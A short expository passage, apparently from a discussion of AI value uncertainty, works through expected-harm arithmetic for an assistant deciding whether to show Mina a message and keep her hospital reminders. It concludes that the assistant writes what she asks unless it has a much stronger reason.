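The assistant can also decide separately about each thing the norm affects. If the probability that Mina owns the norm is 0.73, the assistant would be wrong about 27% of the time if it counted the norm and about 73% of the time if it discounted it. Suppose that missing the message would be four times as bad for a Mina who doesn't own the norm as seeing it would be for a Mina who does. Hiding the message then has the higher expected harm (0.27 × 4 = 1.08, compared with 0.73), so the assistant should show it to her. Cancelling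 the hospital reminders would be much worse for a Mina who owns the duty than keeping them would be for one who doesn't, so the assistant should keep them.

The assistant can do both without deciding whose value the duty is. It could no longer do so if Mina asked it to write back and refuse the job. It could reasonably check that she had seen the deadline, but it would need a much better reason than a probability of 0.5 to write anything other than what she asked for.
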